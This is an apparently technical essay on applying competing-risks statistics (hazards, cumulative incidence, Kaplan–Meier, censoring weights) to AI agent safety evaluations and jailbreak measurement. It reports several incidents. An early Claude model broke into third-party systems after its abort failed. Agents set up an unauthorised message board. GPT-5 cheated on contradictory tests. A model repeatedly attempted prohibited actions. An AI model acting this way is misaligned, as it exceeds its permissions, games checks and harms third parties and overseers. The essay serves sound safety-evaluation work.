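The log has no dedicated field for an agent that gave up or passed its task to a human. UK AISI's *Best Practices for Evaluations* recommends storing the exit reason with each run, but the evaluator has to define the reasons and write the code that saves them.

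### What published evaluations record

Bouke's audit of 102 agent-safety evaluations shows how little of this reaches publication:

| What the evaluation does | Yes | Partly | No | Unclear or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separates running out of budget from failure | 10 | 10 | 79 | 3 |
| Records safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 | 11 | 64 | 1 |
| Separates blocked violations from those that took effect | 11 | 12 | 79 | 0 |
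| Releases data for each attempt | 20 | 6 | 33 | 43 |

The evaluations also used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time. No evaluation recorded everything needed to estimate the hazards of completion, safe stopping and unsafe action together. A study of reasoning effort came closest. It released 840 runs, counted turns, and separated blocked violations from successful ones, but it had no category for an agent that stopped safely.

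"Failure" in the first row often means failing the task, but in a time-to-failure study it means the unsafe event. An evaluation can group runs that exhausted their budget with runs that failed the task and still count unsafe actions correctly, but readers can't then work out the risk set.

Suppose 10 of 100 runs end in an unsafe action on the fifth of ten allowed attempts, and the evaluation records the other 90 only as failed tasks. If those 90 runs used all ten attempts, the rate of unsafe actions is 10 in 950 attempts, or 1.1%. If the agent gave up after two attempts in each of the 90, the rate is 10 in 230, or 4.3%. In both cases, 10% of runs end in an unsafe action, but in the second the agent is about four times as likely to act unsafely on each attempt, and the total stays low mainly because it gives up early.

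The audit's exact counts are uncertain. A second reader went through 30 of the evaluations without seeing the first reader's answers. The two readers agreed on what counted as one attempt in only half of these evaluations, and on whether exhausted budgets were kept separate in about three quarters. A third pass then checked 50 evaluations against the original papers and data, and 57 of its 550 decisions matched neither reader's answer. The other 52 evaluations were read only once.

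The 79 evaluations in the first row also include some that never mention the distinction, though their authors may have the data. Even if every partial or unclear answer were counted as a yes, 21 evaluations would separate exhausted budgets from failure and 38 would record safe stopping as a separate outcome, both still well under half.

*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does separate exhausted budgets from other outcomes. It gave ten models 889 questions that have no proper answer, for example because the question assumes something false. Each model could make up to eight searches per question. Failure here means answering as if the question were sound, and a correct refusal is a competing event. The paper recorded a run that used up its searches without a final response as a third outcome.

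| Model | Unfounded answer | Correct refusal | Searches used up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.7% | 25.2% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26.1% | 16.2% | 54.8% |

The few remaining runs ended in refusals that gave a wrong or vague reason. More than half of Qwen3.6-27B's runs stopped before it had answered or refused, so its much lower rate of unfounded answers than GPT-5.4's may not mean it is more reliable. With more searches, that rate could be anywhere from 26.1% to 80.9%. For a product that also stops after eight searches, 26.1% is the right figure, because runs that use up their searches are then competing events.

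Missing outcomes are also more common on harder questions. Qwen3.6-27B used up its searches on 39.8% of questions that required two steps of reasoning and on 73.4% of those that required five.

### A stop that did not work

A log with a category for safe stopping can still fail to record that an agent tried to stop and couldn't. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a security exercise that required it to retrieve a secret from a target machine. It had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic reports that the model broke into third parties' systems after it was unable to abort the task. According to the passage Bouke quotes, a misconfiguration also stopped the abort command from working, and the model "attempted to give up seven more times".

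A log of final outcomes would show a failure and no safe stop. That is accurate for this harness but gives a poor forecast for a deployment where the abort command works. To estimate the hazard there, the evaluator could end the run at the first attempted abort and classify it as a competing event. This is possible only if the log includes abort attempts that had no effect. Of the 22 incident reports Bouke examined, only this one indicated whether the agent had a way to stop.

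Giving an agent a working way to exit a task can greatly reduce failures. Bouke cites ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. On one group of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time, but 9% of the time when it could flag a task for a human. ImpossibleBench did not record flagging as a separate outcome, so we can't tell from its results how much of the drop came from runs that ended with a flag.

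### What to log at each attempt

Bouke proposes a minimum record with one row for each attempt in each run:

| Field | What to enter |
|---|---|
| Identity | The run, task, model, agent and test condition, and any group of runs that share a task or environment |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task within its permissions |
| Budget | The number of attempts allowed, and whether the agent knows it |
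| Attempt | Its number, starting from 1, in a unit fixed beforehand |
| Event | Continued, completed the task, stopped safely, made a blocked violation, caused an out-of-scope effect, halted by a monitor, or other |
| Effect | Whether an out-of-scope action succeeded |
| Stop attempted | Whether the agent tried to stop or escalate, and whether the harness honoured it |
| Monitor | None, observed only, or halted the run |
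| After a failure | Any detection, recovery or stop that followed |
| Status | Whether the run ended here or was censored at the budget |
| Source | Where to find the raw transcript |

The log should include whether the task was feasible, because an agent with an impossible task can't leave the risk set by completing it. Such an agent may also behave differently. In a 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents in a security test set up an unauthorised message board. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard but possible, so evaluators should record feasibility when they design the task instead of inferring it from the results.

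The effect field separates what the agent tried from what the environment allowed. In one evaluation that Bouke cites, a model attempted a prohibited action in 23 of 25 runs and succeeded in three. A log that recorded only effects would make that model look cautious, even though it was mostly the environment that prevented the harm.

The field for what follows a failure prevents late stops from being misclassified. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a research model stopped its attack once it realised that the systems were real, but it had already broken into one. The time to first failure ends at the break-in, and the run still counts as a failure despite the later stop.

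Bouke's record provides for censoring only at the budget, so evaluators should add the exact reason for any other early stop, such as the error message or the operator's explanation. They should also add the tokens and working time used so far. Here is part of the record for an invented run with a budget of ten attempts:

| Attempt | Event | Stop attempted | Monitor | Tokens so far | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
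| 1 | Continued | No | Observed only | 4,000 | Still running |
| 2 | Blocked violation | No | Observed only | 9,000 | Still running |
| 3 | Continued | Yes, not honoured | Observed only | 11,000 | Still running |
| 4 | Continued | No | Observed only | 15,000 | Censored: server out of memory |

A results file with one line per run would list this run as an error or as a run without a failure. The four rows show that the agent tried to break its limits at attempt 2 and tried to quit at attempt 3. They also show that the run stayed in the risk set for four attempts and that the crash may have been related to the agent's actions.

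## Choosing the failure probability and computing it

After classifying the endings, the evaluator has to choose which probability of failure to compute from the log. In the filtered-model example, the same 100 runs gave a success rate of 28% against the product, which is a *cumulative incidence*, and 36% against the model without its filter, which is a *net probability*. Both calculations start from the hazards.

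### Three quantities

Write T for the attempt at which a run ends and J for the kind of ending. *Discrete-time Competing-Risks Regression with or without Penalization* (2023) gives the usual definition of the *cause-specific hazard* of ending j at attempt t:

P(T = t, J = j | T ≥ t).

The cause-specific hazard is the probability that a run still going at attempt t ends there in a particular way. It is useful for predicting what happens next in a run. For example, an operator deciding whether to leave an agent running after 50 uneventful tool calls needs the hazard from the 51st call onward.

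The cumulative incidence of ending j by attempt K is

P(T ≤ K, J = j),

the probability that a run has ended that way by attempt K, with all the other endings operating. A company that wants to forecast how many conversations with its product will end in a jailbreak needs this quantity.

The net probability is the probability of failure by attempt K in a world without the competing events. It suits "what if" questions, such as how often an attack would succeed if the target could not close conversations.

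| Quantity | Question | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard | How likely is a run that is still going to fail at the next attempt? | Hazard conditioned on competing events |
| Cumulative incidence | What share of runs will fail within K attempts, with everything else that can end them? | Crude risk, subdistribution function |
| Net probability | What share would fail within K attempts if no competing event could end them? | Net risk, marginal cumulative incidence |

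The other names come from *A causal framework for classical statistical estimands in failure time settings* (Young, Stensrud and colleagues, 2018). In the statistical literature, "marginal cumulative incidence" means the net probability, not the cumulative incidence.

Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, recommend hazards for studying causes and cumulative incidence for predictions and decisions. They are wary of net probabilities, because these depend on how one removes the competing events. In their example, a new chemotherapy could eliminate deaths from lung cancer without affecting other causes of death, but if everyone stopped smoking instead, deaths from heart disease would fall too. Similarly, an evaluator could keep conversations open by disabling the target's ability to close them, or by having the attacker write politer messages.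 Politer messages might also be less effective, so the two methods could give different net probabilities.

A net probability is sometimes an attacker's real chance of success. If the attacker can open a new conversation whenever the target closes one, the attacker loses only the attempt that triggered the closure. The chance of a jailbreak within three attempts is then the net probability, provided that attempts work as well in a new conversation as in an old one.

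For agents that may exceed their permissions, Bouke calculates the hazard of failure as the probability that the agent tries something out of scope multiplied by the probability that the environment lets it through. If an agent does so on 2% of attempts and the environment lets 5% of those tries through, the hazard is 0.1%. In an environment that let half of them through, it would be 1%. This assumes the agent would try equally often in both environments, which may be wrong, since what an agent tries depends partly on what its environment offers and on which earlier tries failed.

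### The same choice in drug trials

Researchers who run drug trials have a similar problem when patients stop treatment, switch drugs or die. Under ICH E9(R1), a guideline that regulators and drug companies agreed on in 2019, they should define the *estimand*, the exact quantity they want to estimate, before they design the trial. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) version, *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), defines *intercurrent events* as events after treatment begins that affect "either the interpretation or the existence of the measurements".

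A closed conversation is an intercurrent event in this sense. A crash or an exhausted budget is closer to what the guideline treats as missing data, which the analyst handles after choosing the estimand. The guideline offers five strategies for intercurrent events:

| Strategy | What the analyst does | Example for agents | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Ignores the event and counts any later failure | A filter blocks one action and the run continues | Probability of failure, whether or not a block came first |
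| Hypothetical | Supposes that the event did not occur | The target cannot close conversations | Net probability |
| Composite | Counts the event as a failure too | A monitor's halt counts as a failure | Probability of either ending |
| While on treatment | Counts a failure only if it comes before the event | A jailbreak before the target closes the conversation | Cumulative incidence |
| Principal stratum | Studies only subjects who would not have the event under either treatment | Runs that neither of two safeguards would close | Probability of failure among those runs |

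The treatment-policy strategy cannot be used for closed conversations, because nothing happens after they close. The composite strategy makes sense if the competing event is a bad sign, but it would be perverse for safe stops, because it would count handing an impossible task back to the operator as a failure. The principal stratum strategy is hard to use because an ordinary evaluation runs each conversation under only one safeguard, so the evaluator has to infer what would have happened under the other.

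Statisticians disagree about which strategy cumulative incidence belongs to. Deng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) obtain it from the while-on-treatment strategy in *tteICE*, a software package for such trials. Fang and Jin (2025) argue in *Estimand framework and intercurrent events handling for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* that this strategy does not work for times to an event, and they add a sixth, the competing-risk strategy, for cumulative incidence. The guideline's text seems to support Deng and colleagues' classification, because it applies the while-on-treatment strategy to whether an outcome occurred before the intercurrent event. The quantity is the same under either name, so an evaluator can avoid the dispute by stating it in full, as in "the probability of a jailbreak within three attempts, before the target closes the conversation".

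One study can use different strategies for different events. An evaluator of a coding agent might ignore blocked actions, treat completed tasks as competing events, and ask what would have happened without the monitor.

For a hypothetical strategy, FDA wants researchers to describe the imagined scenario precisely. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that the medication is unavailable or that the patient doesn't need it. Similarly, "if the target does not close the conversation" could mean that the target can't close it or that it has no reason to.

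*Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) criticises ICH E9(R1) for having researchers consider intercurrent events before they specify the treatment strategies and outcomes. Evaluators can avoid this by first deciding whether they are testing the product with its filter or the model alone.

### Computing the three from the hundred runs

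In the hundred-run example, the hazard of a jailbreak was 10% at each of three attempts (10/100, 7/70 and 4/40), and the hazard of the target closing the conversation was 20%. Nine runs crashed after the second attempt. To get the cumulative incidences, the analyst multiplies each hazard by the probability that a run is still going, then adds up the results:

| Attempt | Still going before | Jailbreak | Closed by the target | Still going after |
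|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 20% | 70% |
| 2 | 70% | 7% | 14% | 49% |
| 3 | 49% | 4.9% | 9.8% | 34.3% |
| By attempt 3 | | 21.9% | 43.8% | 34.3% |

The Aalen–Johansen estimate of the cumulative incidence of a jailbreak is 0.10 + 0.07 + 0.049 = 21.9%. The three figures in the last row add up to 100% because by the end of attempt 3 every run has ended in a jailbreak, ended in a closure or survived. The composite probability of a jailbreak or a closure is 65.7%.

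The crashes affect only the size of the risk set at attempt 3. Without them, 49 runs would have made a third attempt, but only 40 did. Each of the 40 therefore stands for 49/40 = 1.225 runs, and the four jailbreaks count as 4.9. This weighting is fair if the censoring is independent.

To compute the net probability, the analyst also treats the closed conversations as censored and uses the Kaplan–Meier estimate. The probability that a run would get through three attempts without a jailbreak is 0.9³, so the net probability is 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1%.

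In 1999, Gooley and colleagues explained the gap between the two estimates by tracking the weight of each censored subject, which Kaplan–Meier shares among the subjects who remain. After the first attempt, 90 runs had not been jailbroken, but the target had closed 20 of them, so each of the other 70 stands for 90/70 runs. The seven jailbreaks at attempt 2 therefore count as nine. By attempt 3, each of the 40 remaining runs stands for 81/40 runs, so the four jailbreaks count as 8.1. With the 10 jailbreaks from the first attempt, the total is 10 + 9 + 8.1 = 27.1. The 5.2 jailbreaks above the other estimate of 21.9 are attributed to conversations that the target had already closed. Counting them is correct when estimating the result for a target that cannot close conversations, but it inflates a forecast for one that can.

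The net probability also depends on the order of events within an attempt. The 27.1% assumes that the target responds to each message before deciding whether to close the conversation. If it decides first, attempt 1 could not have worked in the 20 conversations closed at that attempt. The hazard among the other 80 is 10/80, or 12.5%, and it is the same at later attempts, so the net probability rises to 1 − 0.875³ = 33.0%. Young and colleagues define the cause-specific hazard in this second way, conditioning on no competing event in the same interval. The cumulative incidence is 21.9% under either order.

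A jailbreak and a closure can also happen at the same attempt, for example if the target gives a harmful answer and a filter then ends the conversation. If both have the same time, the software by Deng and colleagues assumes that the intercurrent event, here the closure, came first. Evaluators should recode these runs as jailbreaks before using the software, because the attacker already has the answer.

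Some packages report another hazard, the *subdistribution hazard*, which keeps runs in the risk set after a competing event. In the example, it falls from 10% to 7.8% and then 5.9% because closed conversations accumulate in the denominator. An evaluator who mistook it for the cause-specific hazard would conclude that the target was becoming harder to jailbreak.

### Probabilities that add up to more than one

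A common mistake is to report the Kaplan–Meier figure as the share of runs that will fail. The mistake becomes obvious if the analyst computes this figure for every kind of ending and adds the results. In the example, the Kaplan–Meier figures are 27.1% for jailbreaks and 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% for closures. They add up to 75.9%, although only 65.7% of runs have ended in either way. With the same hazards over five attempts, the figures would be 41% for jailbreaks and 67% for closures, which add up to 108%.

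The total can exceed 100% because the jailbreak figure is calculated as if the target could not close a run, and the closure figure as if nobody could jailbreak the target. A run that the target closes at attempt 2, but that would otherwise have ended in a jailbreak at attempt 4, counts toward both figures. Cumulative incidence counts it once, as a closure.

Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of patients likely to have competing events, all published in leading medical journals. They found problems with competing risks in 35, and 24 of those used Kaplan–Meier estimates that censored the competing events. Only two of the 50 explicitly used cumulative incidence instead. The practice has continued since 2010, when their sample ended. Among 169 papers on the recurrence of meningioma, a brain tumour, published from 2020 to early 2023, 159 used Kaplan–Meier and ten used Aalen–Johansen, according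 to *The importance of considering competing risks in recurrence analysis of intracranial meningioma*.

Adverse events in drug trials are probably the closest medical equivalent of an agent's failures. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* summarises a project that compared ways of estimating their probability, using simulations and data from several sponsors' trials. The choice of estimator mattered more than the amount of censoring or the number of competing events, and the project recommends the Aalen–Johansen estimator whenever follow-up varies or competing events occur.

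Software written for continuous time can also produce totals above 100%, because some programs calculate the probability that a run is still going as exp(−H), where H is the sum of the hazards so far. In the example, this gives exp(−0.9) = 40.7% after three attempts instead of 34.3%, and the three outcomes add up to 109%. Sierra and colleagues avoid the problem in one of their models by multiplying the survival probabilities step by step, as in the table above. The difference is tiny when the hazards are small, as they are for daily deaths in most clinical studies, but an agent's hazard in a single attempt can be 10% or more.

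### When the hazards are constant

If the hazards are the same at every attempt, a short formula can replace the table. Let e be the hazard of failure and h the total hazard of ending in any way, including failure. To fail at attempt t, a run must first get through t − 1 attempts, which has probability (1 − h)^(t−1), and then fail, which has probability e. Adding this up over the first K attempts gives a geometric series, which Bouke writes as

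F(K) = (e/h)[1 − (1 − h)^K].

The bracketed term is the probability that the run has ended by attempt K, and e/h is the share of endings that are failures. In the hundred-run example, e = 0.1 and h = 0.3, so F(3) = (1/3)(1 − 0.343) = 21.9%, as before. With an unlimited budget, the net probability would keep rising toward 100%, but the cumulative incidence would level off at a third because the target closes two conversations for every one that ends in a jailbreak.

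F(K) depends on the size of the hazards as well as the ratio of failures to other endings. Suppose an agent has up to ten attempts, and at each one it is as likely to fail as to finish its task. The cumulative incidence of failure by the tenth attempt is 9.1% if each hazard is 1%, but 44.6% if each is 10%, because far more of the runs have ended by then.

On a continuous clock, such as hours of operation, the formula becomes F(t) = (e/h)[1 − exp(−ht)], where e and h are now rates per hour.

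Bouke also turns the formula around to find the largest budget that keeps the probability of failure at or below some tolerance ε. Setting F(K) ≤ ε and rearranging gives (1 − h)^K ≥ 1 − εh/e. Taking logarithms reverses the inequality, because ln(1 − h) is negative, so the largest admissible budget is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If ε is at least e/h, no budget is too large, because the cumulative incidence never exceeds e/h.

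Suppose an agent's hazard of an out-of-scope action is 0.1% per attempt, and its operator will accept a 1% chance of such an action per run. If nothing else can end the run, the operator can allow ten attempts. If the agent also has a 5% chance per attempt of finishing or stopping safely, the operator can allow 13. If that chance is 20%, the probability of an out-of-scope action can't exceed 0.5%, however many attempts the operator allows.

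The formula holds only if the hazards do not depend on the budget. An agent that knows it has one attempt left may take more risks, so hazards measured with a budget of ten might not apply to a budget of 30, although the estimate for ten attempts is still valid. Evaluators should therefore report whether the agent knew its budget. In Bouke's audit, 90 of the 102 evaluations did not. If the hazards vary between attempts but do not depend on the budget, the operator can instead find the largest admissible budget from the Aalen–Johansen curve, up to the tested budget.

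An operator who launches many runs also needs the probability that at least one fails. For N independent runs, it is 1 − (1 − F(K))^N. If each run has a 1% chance of failure, 100 runs have a 63% chance of at least one. However, runs that share a model and an environment may fail together. Without independence, the 1% figure implies only that the chance of at least one failure is between 1% and 100%.

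### Resampling whole tasks

If the hundred runs in the example were independent, a 95% confidence interval around the 21.9% would be about 14% to 30%. But evaluators usually run each task several times, and runs on the same task tend to end the same way because some tasks are harder than others.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if every run on a task ends the same way. With m runs on each task, clustering multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the hundred runs were ten runs on each of ten tasks and ρ were 0.3, this factor would be 3.7. The hundred runs would then be as informative as 27 independent runs, and the interval would widen to roughly 6% to 38%.

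The evaluator doesn't need to know ρ to calculate an interval. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, takes it into account if the evaluator resamples whole tasks:

1. Draw tasks at random from the original list, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Some tasks will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the runs on each drawn task, with their endings and crashes as recorded.
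3. Recalculate the hazards and the cumulative incidence.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual runs would make the interval too narrow, because it treats ten runs on one task as ten independent pieces of evidence. Even resampling whole tasks tends to make the interval too narrow if there are only about ten tasks.

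The right unit to resample can be larger than a single prompt. Talokar and colleagues used 176 prompts, but these were 44 harmful behaviours, each worded in four ways, so an analyst of their data should resample the 44 behaviours. If agents share an environment or can exchange messages, the unit is the whole group of agents.

New tasks are therefore usually worth more than repeated runs. With ρ at 0.3, running each of the ten tasks 100 times instead of ten would raise the equivalent number of independent runs from 27 to 33. Using the same 1,000 runs to run 100 tasks ten times each would raise it to 270.

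All this assumes that the tasks are a sample from a larger set the evaluator cares about. If the evaluator only wants to know how a model does on these ten tasks, perhaps to compare a new version with an old one, the tasks are fixed, and the evaluator should keep all ten and resample the runs within each.

### When no run fails

The bootstrap doesn't work if no run fails, because every resample then has no failures either and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The evaluator can instead calculate the highest hazard that is reasonably compatible with observing no failures.

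If the hazard is p at every attempt, the probability of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If 300 runs of ten attempts each produce no failures, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.10% per attempt. With one failure, the bound would be about 4.7/n.

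The n in this formula is the number of attempts the runs actually made. Suppose each attempt also has a 20% chance of ending the run in some other way. A run then makes 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹ = 4.46 attempts on average, and 300 runs make about 1,339. The bound rises to 3/1,339, or 0.22%. An evaluator who multiplied the number of runs by the budget would still report 0.10%, less than half the correct figure. Lowering the bound to 0.10% would take about 670 runs.

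If these other endings are competing events, the bound on the cumulative incidence within ten attempts is still about 3/300, or 1%, because the evaluator knows that none of the 300 runs failed. But the bound on the net probability rises from 1% to 2.2%, because the runs provide less evidence about what would happen if they all continued to the tenth attempt.

A judge that misses failures weakens the bound further. The evaluator should divide the bound by the judge's sensitivity, the share of failures it catches, so a judge that catches half of them doubles the bound. The rule of three also requires very large samples when failures are very rare. An evaluator would need about three million responses, all of them safe, to show with 95% confidence that unsafe responses occur less than once in a million tries, the rate in the example by Davidov and colleagues.

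Clustering also matters when no run fails, even though it can't be estimated from runs that all have the same outcome. Suppose the 300 runs were ten runs on each of 30 tasks, and that an agent always fails on certain tasks and never on others. The repeated runs then add no information, so the evaluator has only 30 observations. By the rule of three (3/30), up to about 10% of similar tasks could be ones the agent always fails.

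## When the ending was related to the failure

Independent censoring is an assumption about what runs would have done if they had continued. In the hundred-run example, we get the net probability of 27.1% by assuming that the 42 closed conversations would have kept producing jailbreaks at 10% per attempt. Nobody observed those attempts, so we can't confirm the assumption from the log. Jackson, White and colleagues (2014), in *Relaxing the independent censoring assumption in the Cox proportional hazards model*, point out that it can be wrong in either direction, because patients may leave a trial when they are getting sicker or when they have recovered and no longer need its support.

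Agent runs can also end because a failure was unlikely or because one was close. An attacker tends to abandon conversations that are going nowhere. Those conversations would have had a lower hazard of a jailbreak than the others, so treating them as independently censored makes the net probability too high. A good filter closes the conversations closest to a jailbreak, so the same treatment makes the net probability too low, as in the filtered-model example. *Competing Risks* (Lindqvist, 2006) describes a similar problem in industry, where maintenance crews service a machine part when they see signs that it may fail, so the serviced parts are not typical of the rest.

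A stop can be related to failure even if nobody stopped the run to prevent a failure. For example, agents that get stuck may make extra tool calls and fill the context window sooner, and they may also be more likely to try a forbidden shortcut. Jackson and colleagues reanalysed an HIV-prevention trial with a similar problem. The trial's main analysis censored women who became pregnant, but unprotected sex raises the chance of both pregnancy and infection.

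### One log, three explanations

Suppose an attack gets up to two attempts per run. None of 100 runs ends in a jailbreak at the first attempt, and 50 of the conversations then close. Of the 50 that stay open, 10 end in a jailbreak at the second attempt. Here are three explanations of what the closed conversations would have done:

| Number of runs | Only hopeless conversations closed | Closing was unrelated to success | Mostly promising conversations closed |
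|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, would have ended in a jailbreak | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| Closed, would have survived | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Stayed open, ended in a jailbreak | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Stayed open, survived | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Net probability of a jailbreak | 10% | 20% | 50% |

In all three cases, the log contains 50 closures, 10 jailbreaks and 40 runs that reached the budget. Running the attack another 10,000 times would not show which explanation is right, because every closed conversation would still lack the second attempt.

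Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. In the proof, each subject has a *latent time* for each kind of ending, which is when that ending would have happened if nothing else had come first. The data contain only the earliest of these times. However the latent times are related, some set of independent latent times would produce exactly the same data. A model that assumes independence can therefore fit the data perfectly and still give the wrong net probability. In Tsiatis's numerical example, the true probability of surviving one of two risks to time 10, with the other removed, is 37%, but the calculation that assumes independence gives 14%.

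Recorded differences between runs can overcome Tsiatis's result. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gives conditions under which they do, but the analyst must assume a particular kind of model, such as one in which each recorded factor multiplies the hazard.

The log can show that an ending was related to failure. If conversations in which the target has given a partial answer are more likely both to close and to end in a jailbreak, closing is not independent of failure across all runs. But no test on the log can show that closing is independent of failure once the analyst has accounted for partial answers.

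### The widest possible range

In 1976, Peterson published bounds on the net probability that require no assumption about whether the stopped runs would have failed. The lower bound is the cumulative incidence of failure, which is the correct value if none of the stopped runs would have failed within the budget. The upper bound is the probability that a run has ended for any reason, which is correct if all of them would have failed. In the hundred-run example, the bounds are 21.9% and 65.7%, and the value under independence, 27.1%, is close to the lower one.

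The upper bound allows for a target that closes a conversation before answering the latest message. If the target always answers first, the 9.8% of runs it closed at the third attempt had already survived that attempt, and the upper bound falls to 55.9%.

Slud and Rubinstein (1983) consider Peterson's bounds generally too wide to be useful, even with modest censoring (*Dependent Competing Risks and Summary Survival Curves*). But the bounds do show how much of an estimate comes from the assumption. If a target closes promising conversations, an evaluator who reports 27.1% is giving a figure near the bottom of the possible range, and the true figure is probably higher.

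Lindqvist gives a case in which independence is the most optimistic assumption. Suppose an agent fails at a rate of 1 per 100 hours of operation and a monitor halts it at a rate of 2. If the failure rate without the monitor would also be constant, it could be anything from 1 to just under 3 per 100 hours, and assuming independence gives 1. The rate could be below 1 only if it changed over time, for example because the monitor had been halting mostly harmless runs.

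### Mixed tasks

Pooling different kinds of task can create dependence between when runs are stopped and when they would have failed. Suppose 500 runs request help with hacking and 500 with fraud. At each attempt, the hacking runs have a 20% hazard of a jailbreak and a 40% hazard of being stopped by a filter. For the fraud runs, both hazards are 2%. Within each kind of task, whether the filter stops a run is unrelated to how close that run is to a jailbreak.

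With no filter and a budget of ten attempts, 89% of the hacking runs (1 − 0.8¹⁰) and 18% of the fraud runs (1 − 0.98¹⁰) would end in a jailbreak. The overall net probability is the average, 54%. But if the evaluator pools the runs and censors those that the filter stopped, the Kaplan–Meier estimate is only 33%. The table shows why:

| Attempt | Hacking runs still going | Fraud runs still going | Jailbreak hazard in the pooled runs | Same hazard with no filter |
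|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 11.0% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 480 | 7.3% | 10.1% |
| 3 | 80 | 461 | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 13 | 425 | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 0 | 346 | 2.0% | 4.5% |

The hazard would fall even without the filter because, as Zhao argued, the riskier runs fail first. The filter makes it fall much faster by removing hacking runs that have not yet failed. Kaplan–Meier then treats those hacking runs as if they would have failed at the same rate as the remaining runs, which are nearly all fraud runs.

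The solution is to *stratify*, which means calculating a separate Kaplan–Meier estimate for each kind of task and averaging them. This gives (89.3% + 18.3%)/2, or 54%. The average must weight each kind by its share of the runs at the start, which is one half here, because by the fifth attempt hacking runs make up only 3% of those still going.

Stratifying removes the bias but can't replace the lost data. Only about five hacking runs reach the sixth attempt. The estimate for hacking is 67% after five attempts, and its rise to 89% after ten depends entirely on those runs.

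Stratifying also requires a record of how the runs differ. An unrecorded difference that raises or lowers the hazard, called a *frailty*, can cause the same error within a single kind of task.

Kaplan–Meier can instead underestimate survival if the filter mostly stops the safer runs. Slud and Rubinstein calculated both cases for five equal-sized groups with different failure rates, with about two thirds of the subjects censored. At the time when true survival was 20%, Kaplan–Meier gave 31% if the riskier groups were also censored faster, and 9% if they were censored more slowly. The error was noticeable only when censoring was both heavy and strongly related to risk. In data on 167 patients, adjusting for eight recorded risk factors changed the survival curve by less than one percentage point.

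### Weighting the runs that stay open

Stratifying works for differences that exist before a run begins, such as the kind of task, but is less suited to conditions that change during the run, such as whether the target has started to yield. Analysts can account for these changes with *inverse-probability-of-censoring weighting*, which gives more weight to runs that continue so that they also represent similar runs that stopped. Robins and Finkelstein (2000) applied it in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial* to patients whose recorded health changed during follow-up.

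Suppose 10 of 100 runs end in a jailbreak at the first attempt. In 40 of the others the target gives a partial answer, and in 50 it refuses outright. A filter then closes most of the conversations with partial answers:

| First response | Runs before the filter acts | Runs left open | Weight | Jailbreaks at attempt 2 | Weighted jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 40 | 10 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
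| Refusal | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Total | 90 | 50 | | 7 | 22.5 |

In five runs, the target gave a partial answer and was then jailbroken. The filter left open 10 of the 40 conversations like these, so each had a 25% probability of staying open. Each of the five runs gets a weight of 1/0.25 = 4, because it represents itself and three conversations that the filter closed.

The weighted hazard at the second attempt is 22.5/90, or 25%, and the net probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.75 = 32.5%. Without weights, the hazard would be 7/50, or 14%, and the net probability 22.6%.

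With more attempts and more recorded information, the procedure is:

1. Censor each run when the filter stops it.
2. At every attempt, estimate each run's probability of staying open, using only what the log contains up to that point. A few categories need only simple counts, as above. With many factors, analysts usually fit a logistic regression, a standard model for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome.
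3. Multiply a run's probabilities of staying open so far, and take the reciprocal as its weight. If a run with a weight of 4 then gets through another check that closes half of similar runs, its weight becomes 8.
4. Calculate the hazards as before, but count each run by its weight, both among the jailbreaks and in the risk set.
5. For a confidence interval, resample whole tasks and estimate the weights again in each resample, because the weights are uncertain too.

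Some programs *stabilise* the weights to keep them from becoming very large, for example by multiplying them by the overall probability of staying open. Xuan, Mt-Isa and colleagues (2025) report in *Using inverse probability of censoring weighting to estimate hypothetical estimands* that stabilising does not change a Kaplan–Meier curve for a single group. All the runs at a given attempt are multiplied by the same number, which cancels out of the hazard.

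### When weighting fails

Weighting assumes that the log includes everything that affects both stopping and failure. In the example, it assumes that the closed conversations with partial answers would have been as likely to end in a jailbreak as the ones that stayed open. If the filter closed the conversations with the most dangerous partial answers, the 32.5% estimate would still be too low. Recording the filter's risk score at each attempt would help, because the analyst could compare conversations with similar scores. Howe, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Selection bias due to loss to follow up in cohort studies*, recommend deciding which common causes to record when designing the study.

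Weighting also fails if some kinds of run are always ended early. Suppose the filter had closed all 40 conversations with partial answers. No similar run would be left to represent them, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined. An analyst who used only the refusals would estimate a hazard of 5% and a net probability of 14.5%, when the true figure is still 32.5%. More runs would not help if the filter always closes such conversations. The evaluator could instead have the filter leave a few of them open at random. A harness that always stops a run when its context window is full causes the same problem.

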